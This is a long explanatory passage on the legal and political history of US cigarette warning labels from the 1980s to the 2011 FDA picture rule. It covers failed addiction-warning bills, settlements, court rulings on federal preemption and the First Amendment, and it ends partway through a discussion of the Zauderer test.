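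Many people learned about addiction anyway, from news coverage, doctors and school lessons. C. Everett Koop, Surgeon General from 1981 to 1989, recalled that in the early 1980s no hands went up when someone asked a room of smokers how many were addicted to nicotine. In a note added later to his short speech *Statement by C. Everett Koop* (1988), he put the figure at about 80 percent by the time he wrote the note. This was his impression, not a survey result, but it is a reasonable caution against assuming that smokers know only what they read on the pack.

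### Bills for an addiction warning

According to Koop, the original plan for the rotating labels had five warnings, and the fifth read, "Tobacco contains nicotine which is an addictive drug." The tobacco industry threatened to fight the whole plan. Health officials then heard that the companies would accept the other four warnings if the officials dropped the fifth, and the officials dropped it.

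Koop wrote this from memory years later, and he misquoted the warning that the new labels replaced, so some details may be wrong. But Congress left out addiction again in 1986, when it wrote three warnings for smokeless tobacco. They covered mouth cancer, gum disease and tooth loss, and the false belief that the product is a safe alternative to cigarettes. According to the Surgeon General's fact sheet, scientists had found by the mid-1980s that smokeless tobacco causes both oral cancer and nicotine addiction.

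In September 1988, four months after the addiction report, Senator Bill Bradley of New Jersey held a press conference to announce a bill for a cigarette warning on addiction. Koop appeared beside him but began by saying that he had come to discuss the health evidence and "not this legislation". Koop later wrote that the extra label "never happened".

Representative Jim Slattery of Kansas tried again in May 1993 with a bill requiring packs and advertisements to state that nicotine is an addictive drug. ProPublica's record of the bill lists seven cosponsors, all Democrats. The House sent it to a health subcommittee in June, and it went no further. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told the same subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Republicans won the House that November, and the full committee's new chairman, Thomas Bliley, represented Richmond,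 Virginia, where Philip Morris was a major employer.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, blamed the industry's political donations. It reported "massive increases" between the 1988 and 1992 elections in the industry's soft money, donations to both political parties that federal limits did not cover. Donations alone can't show why a particular bill failed, and most bills die in committee whether or not an industry opposes them. Sponsors of a single-sentence warning bill had a harder problem because nobody needed it to pass. Federal preemption now protected the companies permanently, so supporters of a stronger warning, unlike in 1969, had nothing to offer them in exchange.

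### The 1997 settlement and the McCain bill

By 1997 the companies wanted Congress to limit the lawsuits against them. Some forty states had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and the number of private suits was growing. On June 20, 1997, the companies and a group of state attorneys general announced a national settlement. It would bring a "total reformation and restructuring" of how companies make, market and distribute tobacco, according to the document reproduced in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Text* (1997). The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept some FDA regulation. In return they would get limits on lawsuits, including an end to class actions and to punitive damages for past conduct.

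The settlement also contained nine new pack warnings, the first of which was "Cigarettes are addictive". The companies agreed to this statement even though, by Koop's account, they had kept it off the pack thirteen years earlier. In exchange, they wanted legal protection that only Congress could grant.

Koop and David Kessler, who had just stepped down as FDA commissioner, thought the deal was too generous to the industry. Senator John McCain of Arizona wrote a tougher bill that kept the new warnings but raised the companies' payments to about $516 billion and removed the ban on class actions. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it 19 to 1 on April 1, 1998, with John Ashcroft of Missouri opposed. A week later the companies withdrew their support, then spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements that attacked the bill as a tax increase on working people.

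The full Senate debated the bill for about four weeks. Senators added tax cuts and antidrug programs and argued over how much the lawyers in the state cases should earn. A motion to end debate on June 17 got 57 of the 60 votes it needed, and nearly all of the 42 senators who voted against it were Republicans. A motion to waive a budget rule then failed 53 to 46, which sent the bill back to committee. Republican leaders objected to the bill's cost and to the new federal programs it would create, and senators from tobacco states objected on behalf of their farmers.

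The pack warnings played little part in this defeat. The companies had accepted them the year before, and the warnings would have cost almost nothing compared with the payments. They failed because they depended on the rest of a much larger bill. Slattery's bill had contained only a warning, but it attracted too little support to get out of subcommittee. That November the companies settled with 46 states without going through Congress, and the 1984 text stayed on the pack.

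### The FDA's claim over tobacco

An agency could also try to claim power over cigarettes under existing laws. For most of its history, the FDA had said it could regulate cigarettes only when their makers advertised medical benefits. The CDC gives two examples: Fairfax cigarettes in 1953, whose manufacturer said they prevented respiratory disease, and Trim Reducing-Aid Cigarettes in 1959, which were sold for weight loss.

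In August 1995 the FDA reversed its position. The agency reasoned that nicotine was a drug because federal law defines a drug partly as a product "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". It classed cigarettes as devices for delivering that drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*. Its final rule of August 1996 restricted advertising and sales to minors. The FTC had generally supported the proposal but advised the FDA to tailor its advertising limits narrowly enough to satisfy the First Amendment.

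The FDA did not rewrite the four warnings, because the Labeling Act's preemption clause also applied to it. It came closest when it required the words "Nicotine-Delivery Device for Persons 18 or Older", which described the product and its permitted buyers. Tobacco companies sued before the requirement took effect.

On March 21, 2000, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* that the FDA had no authority over tobacco as companies ordinarily sold it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes if it had jurisdiction, because the food and drug law requires it to keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market and the agency itself had found cigarettes extremely dangerous. But Congress had passed six tobacco statutes since 1965, all on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale, and had repeatedly declined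 to pass bills giving the FDA power over tobacco. O'Connor concluded that Congress had reserved the subject for itself.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought nicotine plainly met the legal definition of a drug. He also denied that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes, because the agency could consider what would happen to millions of addicted smokers if their supply suddenly stopped and reasonably choose a milder remedy.

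The six statutes O'Connor relied on included the 1965 and 1984 labeling laws. Neither expressly barred the FDA from regulating nicotine, but the majority treated both as evidence that Congress did not want it to. Narrow laws about labels thus helped keep the FDA from regulating cigarettes at all.

Even if the FDA had won, the preemption clause would still have kept it from controlling the wording. But an expert agency would have been responsible for tobacco, with the staff and the incentive to press Congress for a better label. After the ruling, the Federal Trade Commission urged Congress to give the FDA the authority by statute.

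That took nine more years. Members of Congress first introduced the bill that became the Tobacco Control Act in the 2003–2004 session, after long negotiations over the competing interests of health groups and Philip Morris. The Senate approved a version in 2004 as part of a tax bill, but House negotiators removed it. On July 30, 2008, the House passed the bill 326 to 102. A Senate committee approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it. The Bush administration opposed the bill, and so did Philip Morris's main competitors, which feared that limits on advertising would protect the market leader. Congress passed the bill in 2009, under a new president.

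### Canada and the tobacco treaty

Canada had the same industry and much the same medical evidence, but its Parliament let the government set warnings by regulation. In 1994, eight short warnings appeared in large black-and-white type on the front and back of Canadian packs. They included "Cigarettes are addictive", "Smoking can kill you" and a statement that tobacco smoke causes fatal lung disease in nonsmokers.

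The companies challenged Canada's law too. In 1995 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down much of it, including the requirement to print unattributed warnings. The companies voluntarily kept the warnings on their packs but attributed them to Health Canada, the federal health department. The court defeat delayed better warnings by only a few years. Parliament passed a new law in 1997, and in 2000 the government issued regulations for sixteen warnings with color pictures, the first of their kind in the world. According to the Surgeon General's fact sheet, the warnings would fill half of the front and back of the pack, with more information inside.

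Regulators can also let a warning get old. Canada could revise its warnings by regulation, which made revision easier, but it did not replace its sixteen pictures from 2000 until 2012.

The same fact sheet reported that Australia had six rotating messages covering a quarter of the front of the pack and a third of the back. It called American warnings "weaker and less prominent than those of many other countries".

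In 2003 the members of the World Health Organization adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005. Article 11 gives each country that joins the treaty three years to require rotating health warnings approved by a national authority. The warnings should cover at least half of the pack's main faces and must cover at least 30 percent, and they may include pictures. The American warnings rotated, but they covered none of the main faces. The United States signed the treaty in 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate for ratification, so the 30 percent minimum has never bound the country.

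### The age of the replacement text

When Congress chose new warnings in 2009, it used the nine from the 1997 settlement. Eight of those matched Canada's eight warnings of 1994, and the ninth, about the benefits of quitting, repeated a sentence that had been on American packs since the 1984 act. Most of the new text was therefore about fifteen years old when it became law.

Congress had good reasons to reuse these warnings. The sentences were short and direct, Canadian smokers had seen them for years, and the tobacco companies had once agreed to them, which probably made them easier to pass. They also covered addiction, stroke and secondhand smoke, the largest gaps in the 1984 label. But Congress added nothing from the Surgeon General's 2004 report, so the new list still had no specific warning about bladder cancer, stomach cancer or cataracts.

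## 1992 to 2008: what states and injured smokers could still do

While Congress left the 1984 warnings unchanged, some states and injured smokers tried to use state law to make cigarette companies disclose more. The Labeling Act's preemption clauses determined what they could do, and a sharply divided Supreme Court interpreted those clauses in 1992, 2001 and 2008.

### Cipollone v. Liggett, claim by claim

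Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, when she was 16. According to *Torts-- Federal Preemption of State Common Law* (Foley and Price, 1994), she eventually switched to a brand called True on the advice of her doctor, who thought it was safer because its maker advertised it as low in tar. She and her husband sued three cigarette companies in New Jersey in 1983, and she died of lung cancer the next year.

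The jury awarded Rose Cipollone's husband $400,000, the first damages anyone had won in a tobacco liability case, because Liggett, which made her early brands, had broken promises about safety in its advertisements before 1966. The jury also found her 80 percent responsible for her own illness, which under New Jersey law left her estate with nothing. An appeals court set the award aside and ordered a new trial. It had earlier ruled that federal law barred most claims about the companies' conduct after the first federal warning took effect in 1966, and the Supreme Court agreed to review that question.

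Seven justices held that the 1965 act did not preempt damages suits. Only four agreed on how to read the broader advertising clause of 1969. Justice John Paul Stevens (1992) wrote for those four in *Supreme Court Rules Cigarette Labeling Act Preempts Some State Tort Law Claims* that the clause barred a claim if the legal duty behind it amounted to a state rule about smoking and health in cigarette advertising or promotion.

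| What the smoker claims about conduct after the 1969 clause took effect | Result | The plurality's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements should have carried more or clearer warnings | Barred | This is a state duty to warn in advertising |
| Advertisements undercut the federal warning by playing down the danger | Barred | Banning such messages is the converse of requiring a warning |
| The company was negligent in testing or research | Allowed | The duty does not concern advertising |
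| The company broke an express promise about its cigarettes | Allowed | The company created the duty itself |
| The company lied about facts in its advertisements | Allowed | The duty not to deceive is not specific to smoking |
| The company hid facts that state law made it disclose outside advertising, for instance to an agency | Allowed | The company can comply without changing its advertising |
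| The companies conspired to mislead the public | Allowed | This too rests on the general duty not to commit fraud |

The plurality's answers decided the case because two of the other five justices agreed that suits over missing warnings in advertisements were barred, making six votes, and the other three agreed that suits over fraud could proceed, making seven.

Companies were therefore much safer from lawsuits if they left a risk out of their advertisements than if they lied about it. For example, a smoker could not win damages by arguing that cigarette advertisements should have mentioned addiction.

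In principle, smokers could still argue that a company should have warned them in some other way. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as leaving room even for damages over the wording on the pack. But several lower courts treated almost any message to smokers as promotion. *Philip Morris Incorporated v. Harshbarger* (1997), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, describes a Florida case in which a smoker suggested warnings through public service messages, seminars and direct mail. The judge rejected all three because they used the same techniques as an advertising campaign. In Alabama, another federal judge refused to make companies tell consumers what additives their cigarettes contained.

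The Cipollone family never had its second trial. It dropped the suit in November 1992, nine years after Rose Cipollone had filed it.

### The Massachusetts ingredient law

The plurality in *Cipollone* said that a state could require companies to report health facts to a state agency. Justice Scalia, who read the preemption clause more broadly, also seemed to accept this. In August 1996 Massachusetts became the first state to pass such a law for tobacco. CNN Money's *What's in your cigarette?* (1996) reported that the companies sued less than 20 minutes later and that several other states might soon pass similar laws.

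The Massachusetts law required makers of cigarettes, snuff and chewing tobacco to send the state health department a report every year with two kinds of information about each brand:

- every additive, in descending order of quantity
- a nicotine rating that would "accurately predict nicotine intake for average consumers"

The department could publish the additives if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that this could reduce health risks. The state's attorney general first had to advise that publication would not unconstitutionally take the companies' property. Under later regulations, the department also had to give a company 60 days' notice, during which the company could change the product, withdraw it from Massachusetts or go to court.

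The confidential federal list of hundreds of ingredients was much less useful because it did not link them to brands. Massachusetts wanted to study how additives behaved when burned together, and whether some increased the nicotine smokers got from supposedly low-nicotine brands. It also wanted to tell smokers what it learned.

The companies argued first that the Labeling Act preempted the state law. Massachusetts was not requiring any words on the pack, so the package clause did not apply and the dispute was about the advertising clause. The companies argued that Congress had decided what they must tell the public about smoking, so the state could not use its health department as a "conduit" for a warning it could not order directly.

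In August 1997 the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, rejected this argument. The court accepted that the law was a state requirement based on smoking and health, but found that the law did not concern advertising or promotion, because a company's duty ended when it filed the report. A company could not avoid that duty by advertising less or by changing its advertisements or label. The court assumed that the state would publish the lists as soon as it could, but said this made no difference.

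The companies also argued that Congress had struck a balance in 1984 by requiring confidential reports. The judges replied that the confidentiality rules, including the locked cabinet, bound only federal officials and covered only the lists the federal government held. Congress had wanted uniform warnings, but the court found no sign that Congress had also wanted uniform ingredient reporting.

The companies then turned to the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. Most states, including Massachusetts, treat trade secrets as property. A district judge blocked the ingredient requirement temporarily in December 1997 and permanently in September 2000. A divided panel of the appeals court reversed that ruling, and the state's attorney general called the reversal "a big public health victory", according to Convenience Store News'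 *Courts Back Tobacco Disclosure Law*. But the court withdrew the panel's opinion and heard the case again.

On December 2, 2002, the court struck down the ingredient requirement by two votes to one. Judge Juan Torruella (2002) wrote in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* that the companies had spent millions of dollars developing formulas for brands worth billions, and had tried and failed to work out their competitors' recipes by chemical analysis. A list of ingredients in order of quantity would make copying much easier, and the state did not dispute that publishing it would probably destroy the trade secret.

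As Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002) summarizes the ruling, the health benefits were speculative and the loss to the companies enormous. Massachusetts also gave the companies no substantial benefit in return, so it could not make them give up their secrets as a condition of selling a legal product. Selya, the second judge in the majority, agreed with the result in *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* but doubted Torruella's analysis.

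The problem was making the ingredient lists public, rather than requiring companies to report them. Texas also required companies to list ingredients by brand in descending order, but it kept trade secrets confidential. Minnesota required reports only on certain additives. Torruella noted that the companies had complied with both laws without ever challenging them.

The court orders against Massachusetts covered only the ingredient lists, so the state could still collect nicotine ratings. In 2006 its health department reported that the amount of nicotine smokers could take in from a typical cigarette had risen about 10 percent between 1998 and 2004, a trend Philip Morris disputed. No federal agency was publishing comparable figures based on how people actually smoke. The public therefore learned something new about cigarettes from part of the state law, though it took a decade.

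The Massachusetts cases bind only the federal courts in the First Circuit, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on a state reporting law for tobacco. The cases still show that a narrow ban on extra warnings can leave states free to require reports, and that a company can defeat a reporting law on other grounds.

### The Master Settlement Agreement and Lorillard v. Reilly

Between the two Massachusetts rulings, the states got much of what they wanted from the companies by contract. On November 23, 1998, 46 states and the four largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which ended the states' lawsuits. The other four states had already settled separately. The companies promised about $206 billion over the first 25 years and further payments after that. They also agreed to take down their billboards and transit advertisements, stop using cartoon characters, stop selling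 branded merchandise such as caps and T-shirts, and fund a national foundation to run antismoking campaigns.

No state could have imposed all of these advertising limits by law. They were enforceable because the companies had agreed to them. Stevens had reasoned similarly in *Cipollone* that a promise in an advertisement binds the company that makes it.

Unlike the failed national deal of 1997, the settlement contained no new pack warnings. It is unclear whether the states could have obtained them without Congress. Courts might have decided that a warning a company had to print under a contract was "required", and therefore barred by the package clause.

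Massachusetts signed the settlement, but its attorney general thought it left gaps. In January 1999 he issued regulations that banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground, including signs inside shops that were visible from the street. In shops near schools, advertisements also had to be at least five feet above the floor, out of small children's line of sight. The regulations also required shops to keep tobacco products behind the counter.

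The companies sued, and in *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Reilly* (2001) the US Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 that the Labeling Act preempted both advertising rules for cigarettes. One of Massachusetts's two arguments against preemption was that its rules were about children's exposure to advertising and so were not "based on smoking and health", as the clause required. Justice O'Connor replied that the state worried about that exposure because smoking harms health, so the two concerns could not be separated.

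The state also argued that the clause covered only what an advertisement said, not where it appeared. Two appeals courts had already accepted this distinction in cases about rules in Chicago and New York. O'Connor granted that it had "some surface appeal" but pointed out that the clause barred any "requirement or prohibition". She also noted that, at the hearing, the attorney general had said his argument would let a state ban all cigarette advertising, even though it could not require a single warning in it. Stevens, in dissent, thought Congress had never meant to take away local control over the location of advertising.

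States could still limit the size and location of advertisements, as long as they treated cigarettes like other products. They could also regulate sales, and the Court upheld the rule that kept tobacco behind the counter. Congress partly reversed the decision in 2009 by letting states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising.

The First Amendment was also an obstacle. The Labeling Act does not cover cigars or smokeless tobacco, so the Court reviewed the same rules for those products under the First Amendment and held that they violated it. The 1,000-foot ban would have covered a large part of the state's main cities and, in some places, ended nearly all outdoor advertising of a legal product to adults. The cigarette rules would probably have failed for the same reason without the preemption clause.

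The decision mattered more for advertising in shops than outdoors, because the settlement had already removed the billboards. According to an FTC report the Court cited, the industry spent a record $8.24 billion on advertising and promotion in 1999. Spending on outdoor advertising had fallen substantially, while spending on promotions in shops and payments to retailers had risen.

### Whether states wanted their own warnings

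None of these cases involved a state requirement for a new health warning on cigarette packs, and there is no well-known example of one from the period. The package clause may have deterred states from trying, or they may not have been very interested.

The nearest attempt was in New York City, which required at least one public health message about smoking for every four tobacco advertisements a company displayed. The messages did not have to appear in the advertisements, but a federal appeals court struck down the ordinance in 1994 because it put a condition on displaying cigarette advertising. The city's later rule requiring warning signs in shops also failed in court. In the *Lorillard* litigation, a trial judge held that the federal clause preempted a provision allowing plain black-and-white signs that read "Tobacco Products Sold Here".

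Some states required warnings where federal law left room. New York passed a cigarette labeling law in 1965, before the federal bar took effect. In the mid-1980s a Massachusetts executive order required warnings on smokeless tobacco, and Congress then barred states from requiring their own. California obtained cigar warnings in 1988. The 1999 Massachusetts regulations covered cigarettes, smokeless tobacco and cigars, but the attorney general wrote label requirements only for cigars.

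Because the same official was regulating several products at the same time, the Massachusetts example suggests that the bar on state cigarette warnings deterred at least one state. However, cigars also needed a label more than cigarettes did, since they carried no federal warning in 1999.

Demand also appears to have been weak. For decades, every state was free to require cigar warnings, but very few did. More than thirty state attorneys general supported Massachusetts in the 1997 ingredient case, but signing a brief costs a state much less than defending a law against the tobacco industry, and by 2002 only Texas and Minnesota had reporting laws of their own.

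Federal preemption probably stopped a few active states from requiring their own warnings, while most of the others would have done nothing anyway. Those few might have been enough to change the warnings nationwide, since cigarette makers, like the cigar makers who had to label for California, might have found it simpler to put one large state's warning on every pack.

### Altria v. Good and light cigarettes

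After *Cipollone*, fraud was smokers' most promising claim, and "light" cigarettes were an obvious target. Companies based the term "light" on the FTC's machine test, despite the test's known flaws.

In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good*, three people from Maine who had smoked Philip Morris light cigarettes for more than 15 years sued under the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices (Stevens, 2008). They did not claim to be ill. They sought refunds for a whole class of customers, arguing that they had paid for a less harmful cigarette and had not received one.

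Philip Morris argued that this was really a claim about missing warnings. The company said it could have avoided any deception by explaining in its advertisements that smokers of light cigarettes often take in as much tar as smokers of regular ones, and that *Cipollone* barred states from requiring such an explanation. A federal appeals court had accepted much the same argument in a Louisiana case, reasoning that terms based on the FTC's test could not be fraudulent.

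In December 2008 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 for the smokers. The majority held that the clause does not preempt claims based on "the duty not to deceive" (quoted in JURIST, *Supreme Court rules state law not preempted in light cigarettes case*, 2008). Stevens, again writing for the Court, distinguished the Maine law from the Massachusetts rules in *Lorillard* because those rules specifically covered tobacco advertising, while Maine's law applied to every business and mentioned neither smoking nor health.

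Philip Morris also claimed that the FTC had approved the word "light". The Court found that the FTC had never required companies to advertise their tar levels or endorsed the term, and that the agency's failure to stop its use did not preempt state law.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, wanted to judge a lawsuit by its practical effect instead of the duty behind it. If Philip Morris lost, it would have to change what its advertisements said about the health effects of light cigarettes, and Thomas thought Congress had barred states from requiring this. He also complained that lower courts found the 1992 test unworkable. He had a point that the line between deceiving consumers and failing to warn them is blurred, since a company can often cure a misleading statement by adding a warning. But on his reading, a company could have made false health claims in its advertisements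 without facing a state fraud suit over them.

The ruling confirmed that complying with the federal warning law did not protect a company that lied. It did not decide whether Philip Morris had deceived anyone, which the smokers still had to prove.

### The corrective statements

The federal government had already won a much larger fraud case. In 1999 the Justice Department sued the major cigarette companies under the federal racketeering law, which Congress wrote mainly to fight organized crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler of the federal district court in Washington found that the companies had conspired for decades to mislead the public. She ordered them to publish "corrective statements" on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, addiction, light cigarettes, how they designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine, and secondhand smoke.

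The companies appealed repeatedly. The appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009, but the parties then argued for years over the wording, including whether the companies had to say they had deliberately deceived Americans. The companies eventually avoided that admission.

The statements appeared in newspapers and on network television in November 2017, more than eleven years after the judgment. One reads, "Smoking kills, on average, 1,200 Americans. Every day." Leaflets attached to some packs followed in 2018, and signs went up in shops in 2023.

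The companies could slow the order down by contesting the text. The preemption clauses did not cause the delay, since a federal court's remedy for fraud arguably fell outside both. The statements were also temporary. The television campaign lasted a year, and the leaflets appeared only for a few short periods.

### Taxes, smoking bans and state campaigns

States had more success with measures that did not require the companies to say anything. In 1997 the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit noted that the Senate report on the 1969 law had said the advertising clause would not affect state taxes, limits on sales to minors or bans on smoking in public buildings.

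Taxes made cigarettes more expensive without any dispute over wording. New York City raised its tax from 8 cents a pack to $1.50 in 2002, and New York State's tax reached $2.75 in 2008. The 1998 settlement also made cigarettes more expensive, as the companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately to help pay for it.

Smoking bans protected nonsmokers, whom the 1984 warnings hardly mentioned. California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces in 1995 and extended the ban to bars in 1998. In 2000, no state had a ban covering all workplaces, restaurants and bars, but half had one by the end of 2010.

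States could also warn the public themselves. California voters approved a 25-cent tax increase in 1988 that helped pay for antismoking advertisements, and Massachusetts voters did the same in 1992. The states could use these campaigns to discuss addiction, secondhand smoke and the industry's conduct in their own words, and could change the message as new evidence appeared.

But a state campaign lasts only as long as its funding. Massachusetts cut funding for its tobacco program by more than 90 percent in the early 2000s. States could also spend their settlement money on anything, and most spent little on preventing smoking. A pack warning costs the state almost nothing and reaches every smoker of the brand, including those who never see a state advertisement.

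Between 1992 and 2008, the Labeling Act stopped states from requiring words on the pack or regulating cigarette advertising for health reasons, and it stopped smokers from winning damages over warnings missing from advertisements. States could still tax cigarettes, restrict where people smoked, require cigarette companies to report to an agency and run their own anti-smoking campaigns, and smokers could still sue over lies. Some of these measures probably reduced smoking more than a better label would have. But none of them let a state correct the label when it left out something important.

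## 2009 to 2013: the Tobacco Control Act and the first picture rule

President Barack Obama signed the Tobacco Control Act on June 22, 2009. It gave the FDA the authority over cigarettes that the Supreme Court had denied it nine years earlier. It also set out new warnings to replace all of the 1984 ones and, for the first time since 1965, gave a federal agency some power over the words on the pack.

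### The nine warnings

*111th Congress Public Law 31*, the published text of the act, lists nine statements, each beginning with "WARNING". Most of them added information missing from the old label.

| 2009 warning | Closest wording from 1984 |
|---|---|
| Cigarettes are addictive | None |
| Tobacco smoke can harm your children | Harm to a fetus only |
| Cigarettes cause fatal lung disease | Lung cancer and emphysema, but not that they kill |
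| Cigarettes cause cancer | Lung cancer only |
| Cigarettes cause strokes and heart disease | Heart disease only |
| Smoking during pregnancy can harm your baby | Two of the four warnings |
| Smoking can kill you | None |
| Tobacco smoke causes fatal lung disease in nonsmokers | None |
| Quitting smoking now greatly reduces serious risks to your health | The same sentence |

Congress also made the warnings much larger. The 1984 text takes up about 4 percent of a pack, on one side. The new warnings would fill the top half of both the front and the back, normally in 17-point type, in black on white or white on black. They would take up at least the top 20 percent of press and poster advertisements. Companies would have to use all nine warnings on each brand in roughly equal numbers over a year and distribute them randomly around the country.

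Congress left the choice of pictures to the FDA. It gave the agency 24 months to issue a rule requiring color graphics "depicting the negative health consequences of smoking" beside the nine statements.

Congress gave the FDA power to "adjust" the labels in two provisions, which it numbered identically, apparently by mistake. One covers only changes that make the words and picture legible and fit them into the space. The other is broader and lets the FDA change the text or pictures to improve public understanding, but only through a formal rulemaking. Congress did not define "adjust", and courts later disagreed about whether it allows the FDA to add warnings to the nine.

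The FDA could also require companies to disclose the levels of chemicals in cigarette smoke. It could not require these disclosures on the face of a pack or advertisement, except for tar and nicotine figures, but it could require them in a leaflet inside the pack.

### A start date that depended on the pictures

Section 201(b) of the act delayed the whole new labeling section, including the new text and the larger format, until 15 months after the FDA issued the picture rule.

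Congress may have wanted companies to redesign their packs only once, adding the words and pictures together. As a result, even the sentence "Cigarettes are addictive", which makes sense without a picture, could not appear on packs until the graphics did.

Congress let the new text warnings for smokeless tobacco take effect without pictures. Section 204 of the same act set out four warnings for snuff and chewing tobacco, covering 30 percent of each of the two main panels, and they took effect 12 months after the act became law. One of them reads, "Smokeless tobacco is addictive." The FDA could add pictures later if it found that they would help. From June 2010, federal law therefore required a warning about addiction on snuff but not on cigarettes.

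The difference came from how Congress drafted the two start dates. If it had used the smokeless timetable for cigarettes, the nine statements would have been due on packs in June 2010, a year before the FDA finished choosing its pictures. The companies might have sued over the size of the text alone, but the 2012 litigation showed that such a case would have been harder to win.

The act also required cigarette packs to state "Sale only allowed in the United States", to help prevent smuggling. This requirement had no health content, but it was delayed too because the act set it to start 15 months after the picture rule.

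The notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* give September 22, 2012, as the start date, 15 months after the FDA issued its first picture rule. Courts have not read the statute as making the nine statements mandatory on that day. One could argue that it did, because the FDA had "issued" a rule even though a court threw it out in August. Judge Willett wrote in 2026 that no warning combining text and graphics had taken effect since the act became law.

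### What changed for states

The act also amended the preemption section of the Labeling Act, and these changes did not depend on the picture rule.

On packs, the new exception for "additional or different statements" covers only those that the FDA requires, so it did nothing for the states.

States and cities regained control over the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content. A city can again keep cigarette posters away from schools if its rule also satisfies the First Amendment, though it still cannot make a company add a sentence about stroke to the posters.

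The distinction between place and content is harder to apply when a government puts its own warning next to the product.

### New York City's picture signs

New York City's health department proposed such a warning two days after Obama signed the act. In September 2009 the city's Board of Health ordered every shop selling tobacco to post a sign, either a small one near each cash register or a larger one wherever it displayed tobacco.

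The city designed three signs for shops to choose from. One showed an X-ray of a cancerous lung, another a decayed tooth, and the third a scan of a brain damaged by a stroke, with the words "Smoking Causes Stroke". Each sign also included a phone number for help with quitting. The city said shops were full of cigarette advertising but had little information about the risks.

Two retailers, two trade associations and three cigarette companies sued in June 2010. A federal judge struck down the rule that December, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed in *23-34 94th St. Grocery Corp. v. New York City Board of Health* (2012).

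The city conceded that its rule was based on smoking and health, but argued that the rule concerned the sale of cigarettes, which states may regulate, and not their promotion. The court disagreed because a shop display promotes cigarettes by showing customers the packs, prices and special offers, and a picture of a diseased lung beside the display changes that message. Signs at the register were a closer question, but New York law required shops to keep cigarettes behind the counter or in a locked container, so a sign near the register would usually be near the cigarettes too.

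The new exception for time, place and manner restrictions did not exempt the rule from preemption, because the exception does not cover restrictions on content and the court had found that the signs altered the content of the display. The city could have used the exception to limit the displays themselves.

The Second Circuit also relied on a Supreme Court statement that Congress considered the federal warnings "both necessary and sufficient" to inform the public. The warnings in force in July 2012, which the opinion listed, were still those of 1984. Congress had voted in 2009 to replace them, partly because they left out stroke, but they still prevented New York from mentioning stroke on a sign beside the cigarettes.

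This case is better evidence that preemption mattered than anything from the 1990s. A large city had designed its own picture warnings, had the legal staff to defend them, and lost because of the Labeling Act. The signs would have hung in shops, though, leaving the pack unchanged. They might also have failed under the First Amendment, a question neither court considered.

### The 2011 rule

The FDA proposed 36 possible images in November 2010 and received more than a thousand public comments. It published its final rule, *Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2011), on June 22, 2011, the last day Congress had allowed. The rule paired one image with each of the nine statements. The images included a man smoking through a hole in his throat, a baby surrounded by smoke, and a dead man with staples in his chest.

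Every image would also carry the number 1-800-QUIT-NOW, which connects callers to counselors who help people stop smoking. Congress had not asked for this in the labeling section, and the FDA added it under its separate power to restrict tobacco sales and promotion.

To choose the images, the FDA commissioned an online study of 18,000 people, which the D.C. Circuit described in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012). A control group saw the new text in the old position on the side of the pack. The others saw the proposed warnings with the picture and the telephone number. Researchers asked both groups whether they intended to quit or avoid smoking, what they knew about the risks, and how they reacted to the warning, including whether it made them feel "depressed", "discouraged" or "afraid".

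Each participant saw a warning only once, so the study could not support firm conclusions about long-term effects in real life, as the FDA acknowledged. The agency said that the study was useful for comparing images, and that research from other countries showed that picture warnings worked. More than thirty countries and territories already required them.

Federal agencies must also estimate the costs and benefits of a major rule, and this estimate became the FDA's biggest problem in court. The agency's economists compared how smoking trends changed in Canada and the United States after Canada introduced picture warnings at the end of 2000. They adjusted for cigarette taxes, attributed all of the remaining difference to the pictures, and assumed that American smokers would respond in the same way.

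The FDA estimated that the warnings would reduce the US smoking rate by 0.088 percent, as the court reported the figure. The agency called its method "rudimentary" and said that the estimate was generally "not statistically distinguishable from zero". The calculation did not account for Canada's tightening of its smoking bans and advertising rules in the same years. With so few years of data, the method could as easily have missed a real effect as shown a false one. Researchers who later reworked the estimate got a much larger number.

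### The First Amendment tests

The tobacco companies challenged the statute before the FDA had chosen any pictures, and later challenged the pictures in a separate case. In both cases, much depended on which of three tests the courts applied.

| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures that companies must make when selling something | The requirement reasonably relates to the government's interest and is not unduly burdensome |
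| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other limits on commercial speech | The interest is substantial, the rule directly advances it, and the rule goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other speech that the government compels or restricts because of its content | The interest is compelling and the rule is narrowly tailored to it |

*Zauderer* concerned an Ohio rule requiring lawyers who advertised fees based on a share of the winnings to say whether they calculated that share before or after deducting court costs. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it informs customers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts from them.

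The Court also wrote that Ohio's rule was reasonably related to preventing deception. It was unclear whether preventing deception was the only reason for a disclosure that qualified for the lenient test. If it was, a health warning would qualify only if the pack would otherwise mislead people.

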